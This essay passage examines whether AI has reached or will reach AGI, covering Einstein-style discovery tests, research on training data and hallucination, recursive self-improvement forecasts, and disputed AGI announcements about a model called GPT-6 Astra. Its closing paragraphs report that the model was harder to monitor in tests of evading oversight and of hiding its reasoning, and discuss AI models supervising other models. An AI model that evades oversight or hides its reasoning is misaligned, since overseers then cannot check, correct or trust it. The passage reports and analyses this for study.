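His history supports the second step. Experiments had shown that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A program that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce, and might have accounted for Mercury's orbit by adding the same planet.

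But Einstein did have a reason to look for a new theory. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy accepts that a model searching the literature for contradictions might find one like this, but replies that finding a contradiction doesn't resolve it. That is true, but a contradiction also gives a machine a way to test its proposals. It could propose thousands of new principles and reject those that fail to remove the conflict or to reproduce the successful predictions of Newton's theory. Zahavy's objection applies to a program that fits curves to planetary data, but it doesn't show that a language model trained with reinforcement learning to search for solutions would fail.

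The third step leaves Zahavy with a narrower claim than his title suggests, because he says the ARC grid puzzles already require abduction. Later scores on those puzzles show that models can find a hidden rule from a few examples, at least when the rule combines simple notions that a designer chose. Zahavy thinks the models lack the physical experience that guided Einstein.

That fourth step is the weakest. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but this is one person's account of his own mind, and other physicists have found new principles in other ways. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives several examples from particle physics. Physicists proposed that quarks have a property called colour because a known particle would otherwise have broken a rule of quantum theory. They proposed the charm quark so that certain unwanted reactions would cancel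 out. Nobody can sense a quark, and in these cases the need for mathematical consistency played the role that Zahavy assigns to the senses. Machines are already strong at mathematics.

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and does not think machines in general are incapable of the leap. He suggests giving them interactive simulations of the physical world, in which a program could cut the lift's cable and observe what happens. Such simulations might well help, even if the argument that machines need them is unconvincing.

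He also raises a difficulty that better mathematics would not remove. Scientists often pursue an idea for years because they believe the world ought to be a certain way, as Johannes Kepler believed the Sun ought to be at the center. The writer Ian Leslie adds the example of Michael Faraday, whose religious belief in the unity of nature encouraged him to look for a connection between forces that seemed separate. Einstein worked on gravity for eight years, though the data hardly required it. The Einstein test doesn't measure this persistence well, because the testers tell the machine that there is a problem worth solving.

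### Would a machine that passed be superintelligent?

Elon Musk has objected that Hassabis's test marks superintelligence, not AGI, because almost no human would pass it. He is right that almost no human would pass, so the test can't define a typical adult's abilities.

Hassabis instead wants AGI to have every ability that human brains have shown, including Einstein's. By that definition the test is fair, but it covers only part of what AGI would require, since he also expects consistent performance across all kinds of task. A machine might invent general relativity and still make mistakes in simple arithmetic, which Hassabis would count as a failure.

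For the same reason, passing would not prove superintelligence. The machine would have matched one of the best physicists in history at one kind of work, which is far less than Bostrom's definition requires. Passing without leaks or excessive hints would still be excellent evidence that machines can replace a scientific framework. Failing would be only weak evidence against AGI in Legg's sense, which requires only what people can typically do.

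## Which abilities would have to advance first?

Lorentz had the equations of special relativity before Einstein did, so knowing more physics would not have been enough to discover the theory. Language models store far more knowledge of physics than Lorentz had, and far more about almost every other subject than any living person has. If knowledge were enough for innovation, they should have been making discoveries for years. When machines surpass humans therefore depends on how quickly they develop any other abilities that innovation requires.

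### Does more knowledge bring innovation?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this puzzle to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic: models had memorised nearly everything that people have written, yet they had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice links between symptoms and find new cures. His example was someone who noticed that a lack of magnesium affects the brain much as a migraine does, and who then recommended magnesium to migraine patients. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), Cowen was less sure, and reported that Patel had heard no good answers.

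The mathematical results of 2026 have made Patel's claim that models discover nothing out of date. But people gave the models those problems, and Patel wanted to know why models with vast memories did not make discoveries without such direction.

On Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Patel that people don't make most of the available connections either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few notice that all four come from an old root meaning luck. There are too many combinations to try, since a million facts form about 500 billion pairs. Patel responded with the example of David Anthony, who used shared words for wheels, carts and horses to argue that many Indian and European languages descend from those of a single group. Genetic evidence supported him about a decade later. Alexander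 thought Anthony had succeeded through years of work and a good sense of which connections to pursue, and that memory alone would not have been enough.

Alexander was there with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also pointed out that nobody had trained models to make such connections, and that predicting text does little to encourage it. This reply has held up well, because companies have since trained models heavily on mathematics, and most of the discoveries have come from that field.

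The essay *LLM Daydreaming* proposes a procedure for finding new connections between facts. A program picks two stored facts at random and prompts a model to connect them. A second model judges the result, and the program stores any good idea so that it can be combined with others. Because nearly all pairs yield nothing useful, this could multiply the cost of running a model by up to 20, though the essay's figure is a guess. The essay reports no trial of the procedure, which would also fail if the second model could not tell a good idea from a merely surprising one.

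Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the problem is deeper. He writes in *The Einstein AI model* that he got top marks at school by working out what the examiners wanted, then discovered as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher who could invent only minor variations on what was already in books. In his view, today's models are excellent students of the same kind, while science advances through people who ask questions nobody else has thought to ask. His example is Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who proposed editing genes with CRISPR, which biologists had known as part of the bacterial immune system.

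Wolf calls move 37 a good student's answer to a question defined by the rules of Go. He says that matching Einstein's achievement would mean inventing the game, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025). He also predicted that a model would soon write a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians could, but said he would not count this as a revolution. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute him, because they belong to step 3 of the five-step scale and he is asking for steps 4 and 5.

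Wolf's distinction is stronger than his evidence for it. His few examples of famous scientists who struggled at school do not show that good students make poor discoverers, because we would also need to know how many discoverers were good students. He also describes everything except the rare revolutions as mostly noise, even though that would include Coulomb's law on Kuhn's account.

In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading more makes a model more original. They had GPT-4.1 write theories on 100 topics in AI research, either from memory or from evidence a program had extracted from up to 100 papers on the topic. They told it to aim for accuracy in some runs and for novelty in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how novel the theories were. Jansen and colleagues then searched papers from the following six months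 for results that supported or contradicted the theories' predictions.

| Aim | Source | Novelty rating out of 10 | Support in later papers that tested the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 5.8 | 88% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 5.8 | 90% |
| Novelty | Memory | 6.3 | 34% |
| Novelty | Papers | 6.1 | 61% |

Reading the papers made the more adventurous theories much more likely to be right, but no more novel. The later papers tested only 4 per cent of the adventurous laws written from memory and 16 per cent of those written from papers, so the estimates of how often those laws were right are rough. A model's rating of novelty is also a poor substitute for an expert's. Still, the experiment suggests that knowledge helps a model more with rejecting bad ideas than with having new ones.

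### Facts seen only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) give a more exact answer to Patel's puzzle in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They argue that the amount of training data matters less than the share of facts that appear in it exactly once.

The argument starts from a statistical rule named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a species new to her is then about 20 per cent. If she had seen every species many times, she could expect few surprises. Similarly, if a large share of the facts in a body of text appear only once, this suggests that many more facts are missing from it.

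In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this rule to explain hallucination. They showed that a calibrated model, here meaning one whose statements follow roughly the same frequencies as statements in the world, must sometimes produce statements that were not in its training data. Most possible statements are false, so most of these will be false too. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, extend the result to models that are not calibrated and show that more training data alone would not solve the problem. They use "innovation" for any output from outside the training data, true or not, so their result concerns novelty but not value.

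Both of these proofs assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as the year in which a novel came out. However, Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under these assumptions almost no discovery would be possible for any learner, human or machine. A chemist knows that some untested compounds are much more plausible than others. They therefore assume that there is a frontier of plausible candidates, surrounded by a far larger number of hopeless ones. If we leave out the corrections for poor calibration and small samples, their theorem is:

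a × (1 − r) × s ≤ expected share of discoveries ≤ b × s

Here s is the share of once-seen facts in the training data, and r is the fraction of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. Each candidate on the frontier has a probability between a and b of being true. If s is 20 per cent, a is 10 per cent, b is 50 per cent and r is one half, then between 1 and 10 per cent of the model's output should be discoveries.

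The same assumptions imply that discovery and hallucination are linked. If the candidates a model proposes from the frontier have an even chance of being true, it will produce on average one false statement for every discovery, and if they have a one in ten chance, it will produce nine. A model can hallucinate less by staying close to what is known, but its discoveries will then be more modest.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theorem on two small models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to name a material given its chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of its crystal structure. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the other task, the models had to propose how to change a stretch of DNA to produce a given pattern of activity in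 three cell types.

For each task, the researchers built 11 training sets of equal size, with the share of once-seen examples rising from 0 to 100 per cent. For the materials, an example counted as once-seen if no other example combined the same elements. In both tasks, the models found more of the correct answers as this share increased, whether they had one attempt or sixteen. In a further test on unseen materials from the 2024 database, hallucinations increased as well, as the theory predicts. When the researchers trained a model on the same examples three or five times, the advantage of once-seen examples disappeared.

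A set with more once-seen examples usually also covers more combinations of elements, which might explain the result. To rule this out, Uzunoglu and colleagues built further sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations, and the effect remained. But these sets still differed in how the examples were spread across the combinations. Every combination had two examples in the set with no once-seen examples, while 1,000 of the combinations had six each in the set with 40 per cent once-seen. A model may learn something from six related materials that it can't learn from two.

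The "discoveries" in this experiment were also new only to the model, because the answers were already in a database, so they belong at step 2 of the five-step scale. The experiment still gives a plausible answer to Patel. Much of the text a language model trains on repeats earlier training text, and repetition improves recall without preparing the model for what nobody has written down.

### Where a computer can check the answer

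The theorem describes a model's output before any filtering. Suppose one attempted proof in a thousand is correct. With Lean, which checks proofs automatically, a company can generate thousands of attempts, discard the failures and publish the rest. In a field without such a checker, a person would have to examine about a thousand attempts to find one that works.

This suggests a rival explanation of the record so far, which is that progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking separates good output from bad and supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. The essay *A Bear Case* predicted that such training would not meaningfully generalise beyond fields where checking is easy. It also predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring only small conveniences and meaningless gains on benchmarks. The second prediction looks poor after the mathematical results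 of 2026, but the first has held up better. The famous results are nearly all in mathematics and computer science, and the evidence from biology and open-ended research is thin.

Training on checkable problems seems to improve other work too, but more slowly. Agents have quickly improved at whole freelance projects, even though people judge the results. OpenAI published its proof of the Kakeya conjecture without Lean code, and that proof contained the most original method.

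The two explanations are compatible. The training data may determine how many good candidates a model can generate, while the checker determines how easily anyone can find them among the bad ones. In materials science, for example, better data would lead to better candidates, but somebody would still have to make each material to test it.

### Learning on the job

A new laboratory member is of little use in the first week but valuable after a year because of continual learning, the ability to retain knowledge and skills gained from experience. New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) sums up Dwarkesh Patel's complaint about language models as "They can't learn!" It quotes an essay in which he argues that large companies don't use the models widely because the models lack fundamental abilities, not because managers are too conservative.

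*LLM Daydreaming* compares a model whose parameters stay fixed to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. Its author knows of no one with the condition who has produced a major new idea. If the inability to form new memories is also the obstacle for models, it would hold back nearly every other ability, because a researcher's judgement comes largely from years of failed attempts. GPT-5's score of 0 for storing long-term memories would then matter more than its overall score of 57.

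An agent can write notes and read them later, so the comparison with amnesia is overstated. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC games with a harness that preserved its reasoning. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours made progress by passing written ideas between groups. So a machine can make at least some discoveries without changing its parameters. Notes are less likely to be enough for work that takes years, since much of an expert's skill is hard to put into words.

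Engineers could also let the parameters change. *LLM Daydreaming* mentions dynamic evaluation, an established technique that keeps training a model on the text it is processing. The hard part is getting a model to learn the right things from experience without losing what it already knows. None of the published results from 2025 or 2026 described here shows a frontier model becoming an expert this way over months of work.

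### Choosing what to investigate

Kokotajlo's group defines research taste partly as the ability to choose the right experiments and learn a lot from each one, rather than waste computing time on useless ones. Poor taste could limit the value of every other research skill, because testing ideas a hundred times faster helps little if they are the wrong ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI's research taste. Its lead author works at METR, which measures AI capabilities. The paper cites a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which raters scored AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. But Trehan and Chopra found in 2026 that AI systems had weaknesses both in taste and in carrying out the research. Ratings of untested ideas are also weak evidence of taste, because an idea can impress a reader and then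 fail when somebody tries it.

The more direct tests are less favourable. The original researchers rejected the work of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, and when GPT-5.4-mini chose among its own formulas, it usually passed over a better one. Companies have since released better models, but both results agree with Wolf's view that answering a question and choosing one are different skills.

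### Few examples and long tasks

A machine that needs thousands of examples can't learn a new field until enough data accumulates. Patel told Alexander and Kokotajlo that machines still learn less efficiently from data than brains do, and that closing the gap might take a different kind of data, which machines would have to collect in the real world. Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar games shows that a model can learn a lot from a few trials, at least after enormous preparation.

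The experiments on materials and DNA are less encouraging about how far such preparation carries over. A model that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained only on the DNA task did much worse on materials than one trained on materials, and adding more DNA examples that it saw only once did not help. When they trained a model on both tasks, such examples did tend to improve its performance on materials. Experience in one science seemed to supplement experience in another but not replace it. These models were small, and a frontier model might transfer more.

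Long projects also require reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes will finish a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. Small improvements in per-step reliability can therefore make long tasks practical, and the ability to notice and repair mistakes would help even more.

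In April 2025, Alexander and Kokotajlo forecast that agents would still not work alone for long periods by the end of that year. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report from the companies' own documents that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but have low success rates on complex debugging. A program can score every attempt at an optimisation problem, so an agent learns at once when it has gone wrong, while a difficult bug may give it no useful signal until the end. Unreliability is therefore a greater handicap where checking is slow, which includes most work outside mathematics and programming.

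### Physical experiments

Physical experiments would still be necessary even if a model had all of these mental abilities. Better models can reduce the number of experiments by proposing better candidates, but someone still has to make the new material or give patients the new drug. Like the clinical trials that Frey describes, these steps slow both people and machines.

AI research mostly avoids this delay. When Patel suggested that a lack of contact with the outside world might hold up AI researchers, his guests replied that most of the facts those researchers needed would be in the data centre. But a company can still run short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10 per cent. If better AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips, the supply of chips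 will determine how fast research advances. Attempts to measure how well one can replace the other have been inconclusive.

### Could AI research bring the other abilities?

The ability to do AI research is different from the others because a machine that had it could work on the rest. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion relies on this. In their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors divided the process into milestones and guessed how much each would speed up progress in AI algorithms.

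| Milestone | What the machine can do | Guessed speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the programming | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole research process, in much the way people do it | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research of a quality beyond the best people | Hundreds of times, perhaps 1,000 |

In this scenario, programming comes first, and the automated programmers still lack research taste and organisational skill. They do the routine work quickly, which helps people supply those abilities sooner. The guesses apply only to algorithms. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, the superhuman coder would make AI progress as a whole only about 2.5 times as fast.

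Patel objected that more researchers might not help much. He had heard that only 20 to 30 people at a leading company work on its core training methods, and thought it would hire every mathematics graduate it could find if more people helped. Kokotajlo's group accepts that a million copies of a researcher would get in each other's way. It expects most of the benefit to come from machines that think faster and eventually have better taste. The argument therefore depends on research taste, the ability with the weakest evidence.

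The AI Futures Project's later model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), keeps automatic programming as an early milestone and superintelligence as a late one. It puts full automation of programming three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the group now thinks AI will speed up research less before that point.

Estimates of the current speed-up vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of about 4 times. Favaro and Clark report that the code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The first two figures are self-reports, and the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, as the gap between commits and finished releases on GitHub showed. All three figures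 are rising, but none measures how much faster the models themselves improve.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if companies stopped adding people and chips. In their model, this happens if:

return to research × gain in research effort × gain in capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when engineers can train an equally capable model with half the computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

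Efficiency will keep growing at the same rate only if research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. The 4.5 extra points must therefore double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by only about half, so progress would slow without more people and chips. They add that the gain per point has been increasing.

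The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The paper assumes that efficiency triples each year, but also cites an estimate of a tenfold increase. If the tenfold figure is used and nothing else changes, the required gain falls to about 7 per cent, and the present 9 per cent would already be enough. But OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the requirement again. The calculation is most useful for showing which figures the companies would have to publish.

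Observers cannot tell whether AI progress is self-amplifying by watching how fast the models improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying process can begin before any acceleration is visible. If companies learn from one another, the whole industry could enter such a process even if no single company had done so.

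A strong feedback loop might still leave many abilities unimproved. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become excellent at the narrow ones, which are easy to check, while a lack of data holds back the others. Algorithmic improvement can also stall. Suppose that two parts of training each use half the computing, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that part eventually needs no computing, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the other part.

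### Why the last abilities may take longest

The 2017 note *Machine Intelligence and Human Intelligence* argues that engineers first automate the abilities that are easiest for machines, so the ones still missing at any time tend to be harder than those already automated. Just before machines surpass people at everything, people will lead only in the abilities that suit machines least. If the remaining problems get harder faster than machines improve, progress will slow as it nears completion. Commercial motives could add to the delay. DeepMind gained enormous publicity by winning at Go, but nobody would gain as much by winning at a second game of equal difficulty.

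The argument is a good reason not to assume that rising benchmark scores will reach 100 per cent. GPT-5 fits it, since its scores rose to full marks in reading and mathematics while its score for memory storage stayed at zero. But it is easy to misjudge which abilities will be harder for machines. The same note expressed doubt that recent advances in image recognition had sped up science, because people still had to read papers, write programs and write up the results in English. Language models can now do a large part of all three, so one method has worked on abilities that had looked like separate hard problems.

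Companies may also have more reason to work on the last abilities than on the earlier ones. Once machines can do nine-tenths of a job, the remaining tenth limits the value of the rest. If machines take over AI research, the problems may get harder while the researchers get better, so the outcome would again depend on the strength of the feedback.

The table below gives a judgment on whether each ability is necessary or sufficient to meet Bostrom's standard of greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains. "Necessary" means that a machine could not meet the standard without the ability or an equally good substitute. "Sufficient" means that a machine with the ability would also gain the others.

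| Ability | Necessary, sufficient or an early sign? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine knowledge | Necessary | It helps a model to reject bad ideas, but models already have it without leading in every field |
| Solving open problems that a computer can check | Early sign | Success may depend on the checker, which most fields lack |
| Continual learning | Necessary | Notes can replace it for days, but probably not for years of experience |
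| Research taste | Necessary | Without it, people still have to choose the questions |
| Learning from few examples | Necessary | New fields have little data |
| Reliability over long work | Necessary | Most long projects have no automatic check for mistakes |
| Carrying out physical experiments | Necessary in the natural sciences | People could do the laboratory work, but the machine would then depend on them |
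| Programming for AI research | Early sign | It speeds up research without deciding what to study |
| The whole of AI research | Possibly sufficient | It could bring the rest if the feedback is strong enough and reaches beyond tasks that are easy to check |

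## Has the threshold already been passed, as some now claim?

Since 2023, people have repeatedly announced that AGI has arrived. They have said this of systems as different as the first ChatGPT and GPT-6 Astra, so they can't all have the same threshold in mind.

### The claims

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that models such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared those models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They considered the models general in their topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, and also in their "instructability", the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples. This lets users give the models tasks that their engineers did not have in mind. They conceded that the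 models invented citations and got simple sums wrong. They wanted general intelligence to be assessed on a scorecard with many dimensions instead of with a yes or no.

In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas repeated the claim to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write.

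Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in Nature, not a research paper. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires ordinary conversation, the next expert work such as olympiad gold medals, and the highest revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues place current models on the second tier. They don't require the third, because hardly any human would reach it.

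OpenAI isn't officially calling GPT-6 Astra AGI, although its president, Greg Brockman, personally thinks "we're there", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At the launch, Brockman told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the moment AGI was created, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

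The boldest claim came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* quotes him as saying that at the start of the year AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientist, "and now it's mostly smarter than them".

### The denials

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and its games test only a small part of that. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported.

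Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. He called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) adds that Marcus listed ten requirements for AGI and said Astra met only one or two.

Musser also interviewed two researchers who worked on AGI long before companies took up the term. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. He expects such a system to be more compact than a person and to have read far less, yet to learn and reason better.

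### What each claim assumes

The claims differ in which humans they use as the comparison, which abilities they include and how they combine those abilities. Huang specified none of these, so nobody can test his claim. The table covers the other claims, on the assumption that Brockman meant AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

| Claim | Compared with | Abilities and rule | Where it holds | Where it fails |
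|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | No fixed human level | Tasks posed in language; breadth matters more than skill | Models attempt tasks that nobody trained them for | If someone takes it to mean that the models of 2023 matched a typical adult |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Individual people | Almost all cognitive tasks, with allowances for gaps | Examinations, conversation, mathematics | Lasting memory, long projects |
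| Brockman, September 2026 | Working people | Most economically valuable work, done autonomously | Perhaps short office tasks | Whole freelance projects, physical work |
| Altman, November 2026 | The best scientists | "Mostly smarter", with no list or rule | Breadth of knowledge, many stated problems in mathematics | Choosing problems, experimental science |

Chen and colleagues begin with a demanding rule, since "almost all" tasks leaves room for few exceptions, but they then make several. To the objection that models need huge amounts of data to learn, they answer that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. To the objection that models don't set their own goals, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked a question. They dismiss the objection that models lack bodies because, they say, people raise it only against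 AI. Daniel Story, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling, because they defined general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes moving.

Each exception is defensible, but each weakens the claim of "almost all". Memory is the clearest example. GPT-5, released six months before the comment, had almost no lasting memory. Another commenter, David Duffy, compares such gaps to the memory loss of people with Korsakoff's syndrome, and says that they don't rule out general intelligence. He is right that people with this memory loss can still have general intelligence, but someone who can't remember yesterday can't do most jobs. General intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks, and the comment argues well for the first but only weakly for the second.

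Brockman's claim is the easiest to test because the charter sets a definite standard. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists OpenAI's own results for Astra, including 59.3 per cent on the office workflows of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step work. Snorkel AI measured a much lower rate on its own version of Agents' Last Exam. None of these results compares Astra with people doing the same tasks. Much valuable work, such as nursing and building, is physical. On the published evidence, Astra does not meet the charter's definition.

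Altman's "mostly" could mean most scientists, most scientific tasks or most of the time. His claim has some support in mathematics, where OpenAI's models solved several stated problems in 2026 that had defeated leading mathematicians. In the same talk, however, he said that AI could do "a lot of parts" of white-collar jobs, not whole jobs. If both claims are true, AI's abilities are very uneven, and "smarter" describes only its strongest areas.

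### Disagreements about facts and about words

Agüera y Arcas and Bach both know that language models read vastly more than any person. Agüera y Arcas judges a model by what it can do after all that reading, while Bach thinks it should have needed much less. A higher benchmark score would not bring them closer together, so they probably disagree about what "intelligence" means.

The chess example hides a factual question behind that difference. Two masters of equal strength may have learned at different speeds, which doesn't matter as long as they keep playing chess. If the rules changed, the faster learner would probably adapt sooner. The learning efficiency of frontier models, as Chollet defined it, is still unknown.

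Goertzel's remark about his own use of Astra is also a factual claim, but it reports one person's experience. Nick Fischer, who found his algorithm for the Hyperclique problem in a long chat with Astra, had a very different experience. Whether models have a "creative spark" depends partly on what the phrase means. If it means producing a new method, OpenAI's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, announced five weeks after Goertzel's interview appeared, is strong evidence that a machine can have one. Goertzel may still be right if the phrase means finding one's own problems.

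The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection in reply to the Nature comment. A machine that only looked up its replies in a table, with a suitable reply listed for every possible typed conversation, would behave like a person, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that intelligent behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a computer than in a person, whom we already know to have a human brain.

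His example shows that intelligence can't simply mean behaviour, but it shows less about language models. A complete table would be larger than the visible universe, so a model with far less storage has to find regularities instead. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

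Some critics find fault with the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature comment, treats intelligence as a set of intertwined abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. A critic quoted by Information Age argues that there is no stable definition or measure of AGI, so she does not believe that Astra qualifies. Her reason is sound, but it would justify withholding judgement on any machine, however capable.

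### Moving goalposts

Each camp accuses the other of changing the standard to suit its answer. Musser writes that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary after every success, from chess to chatbots, to keep machines outside it. Chen and colleagues complain that sceptics keep predicting that machines will fail just beyond what they have already achieved.

Raising the bar is sometimes reasonable. Many people once expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so people could replace chess with a better test without changing what they wanted to measure. The fairest way to judge whether a sceptic is raising the bar reasonably is to check what they said beforehand. ARC Prize stated when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so its refusal in September was consistent with its earlier position.

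Marcus's case is less clear. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus helped write the definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues, which describes a well-educated adult, but judged Astra by ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thinks several of those requirements look more like superintelligence. If so, Astra could fail them and still be AGI by the definition Marcus signed. A written list does have the advantage that nobody can quietly make it harder once the next model comes out.

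In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), a reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Marcus recalled that in the 1960s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought a summer would be enough to solve computer vision. Past false alarms justify asking for good evidence, but they can't show that a later claim is false.

Companies have moved the standard the other way. The Verge reported that Altman's idea of AGI sounded "less grand" at the DealBook Summit in late 2024 than it used to. He later told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". According to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a few days afterwards he called this a spiritual statement and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Windows Central reports another version, in which AGI might already have "whooshed by".

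Days before the launch of Astra, Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term. Brockman then welcomed everyone to the AGI era and said it made no difference whether people thought it began with this model, the last one or the next. A threshold that any of three successive models might have been the first to cross is too vague to support an announcement. OpenAI could have used the much clearer definition in its charter and reported how Astra compares with people across a representative sample of paid work.

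### Who can judge?

People could sometimes confirm that a machine was smarter than the smartest scientists, because judging a result can take less ability than producing it. A beginner can see that the chess program Stockfish has won a game, and the proof checker Lean can verify a proof it could never have found. Confirmation is hardest when no visible result will settle the matter soon. If a model recommended a research programme that leading biologists considered misguided, they could be rejecting a bad idea or failing to recognise a better one, and it might take ten years to find out which.

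The physicists who accept OpenAI's Yang–Mills result do not claim to fully understand its written proof. They can tell that the result is true, but they have little basis for judging how original the argument is if they can't fully follow it.

Other models could help, and Fried reports that OpenAI for the first time gave them a significant role in supervising training, in Astra's case. A strong model may detect errors that people miss, but it may also make the same errors as the model it is judging, particularly if both learned from similar text. People therefore still have to test the judging model on questions whose answers they know.

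OpenAI has also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company called this a serious decline, although the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Readable reasoning matters for measuring intelligence as well as for safety. In OpenAI's programming audit, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it was relying on memory. If reasoning becomes harder to read, testers will find it harder to tell whether a model worked out a solution or recalled it.

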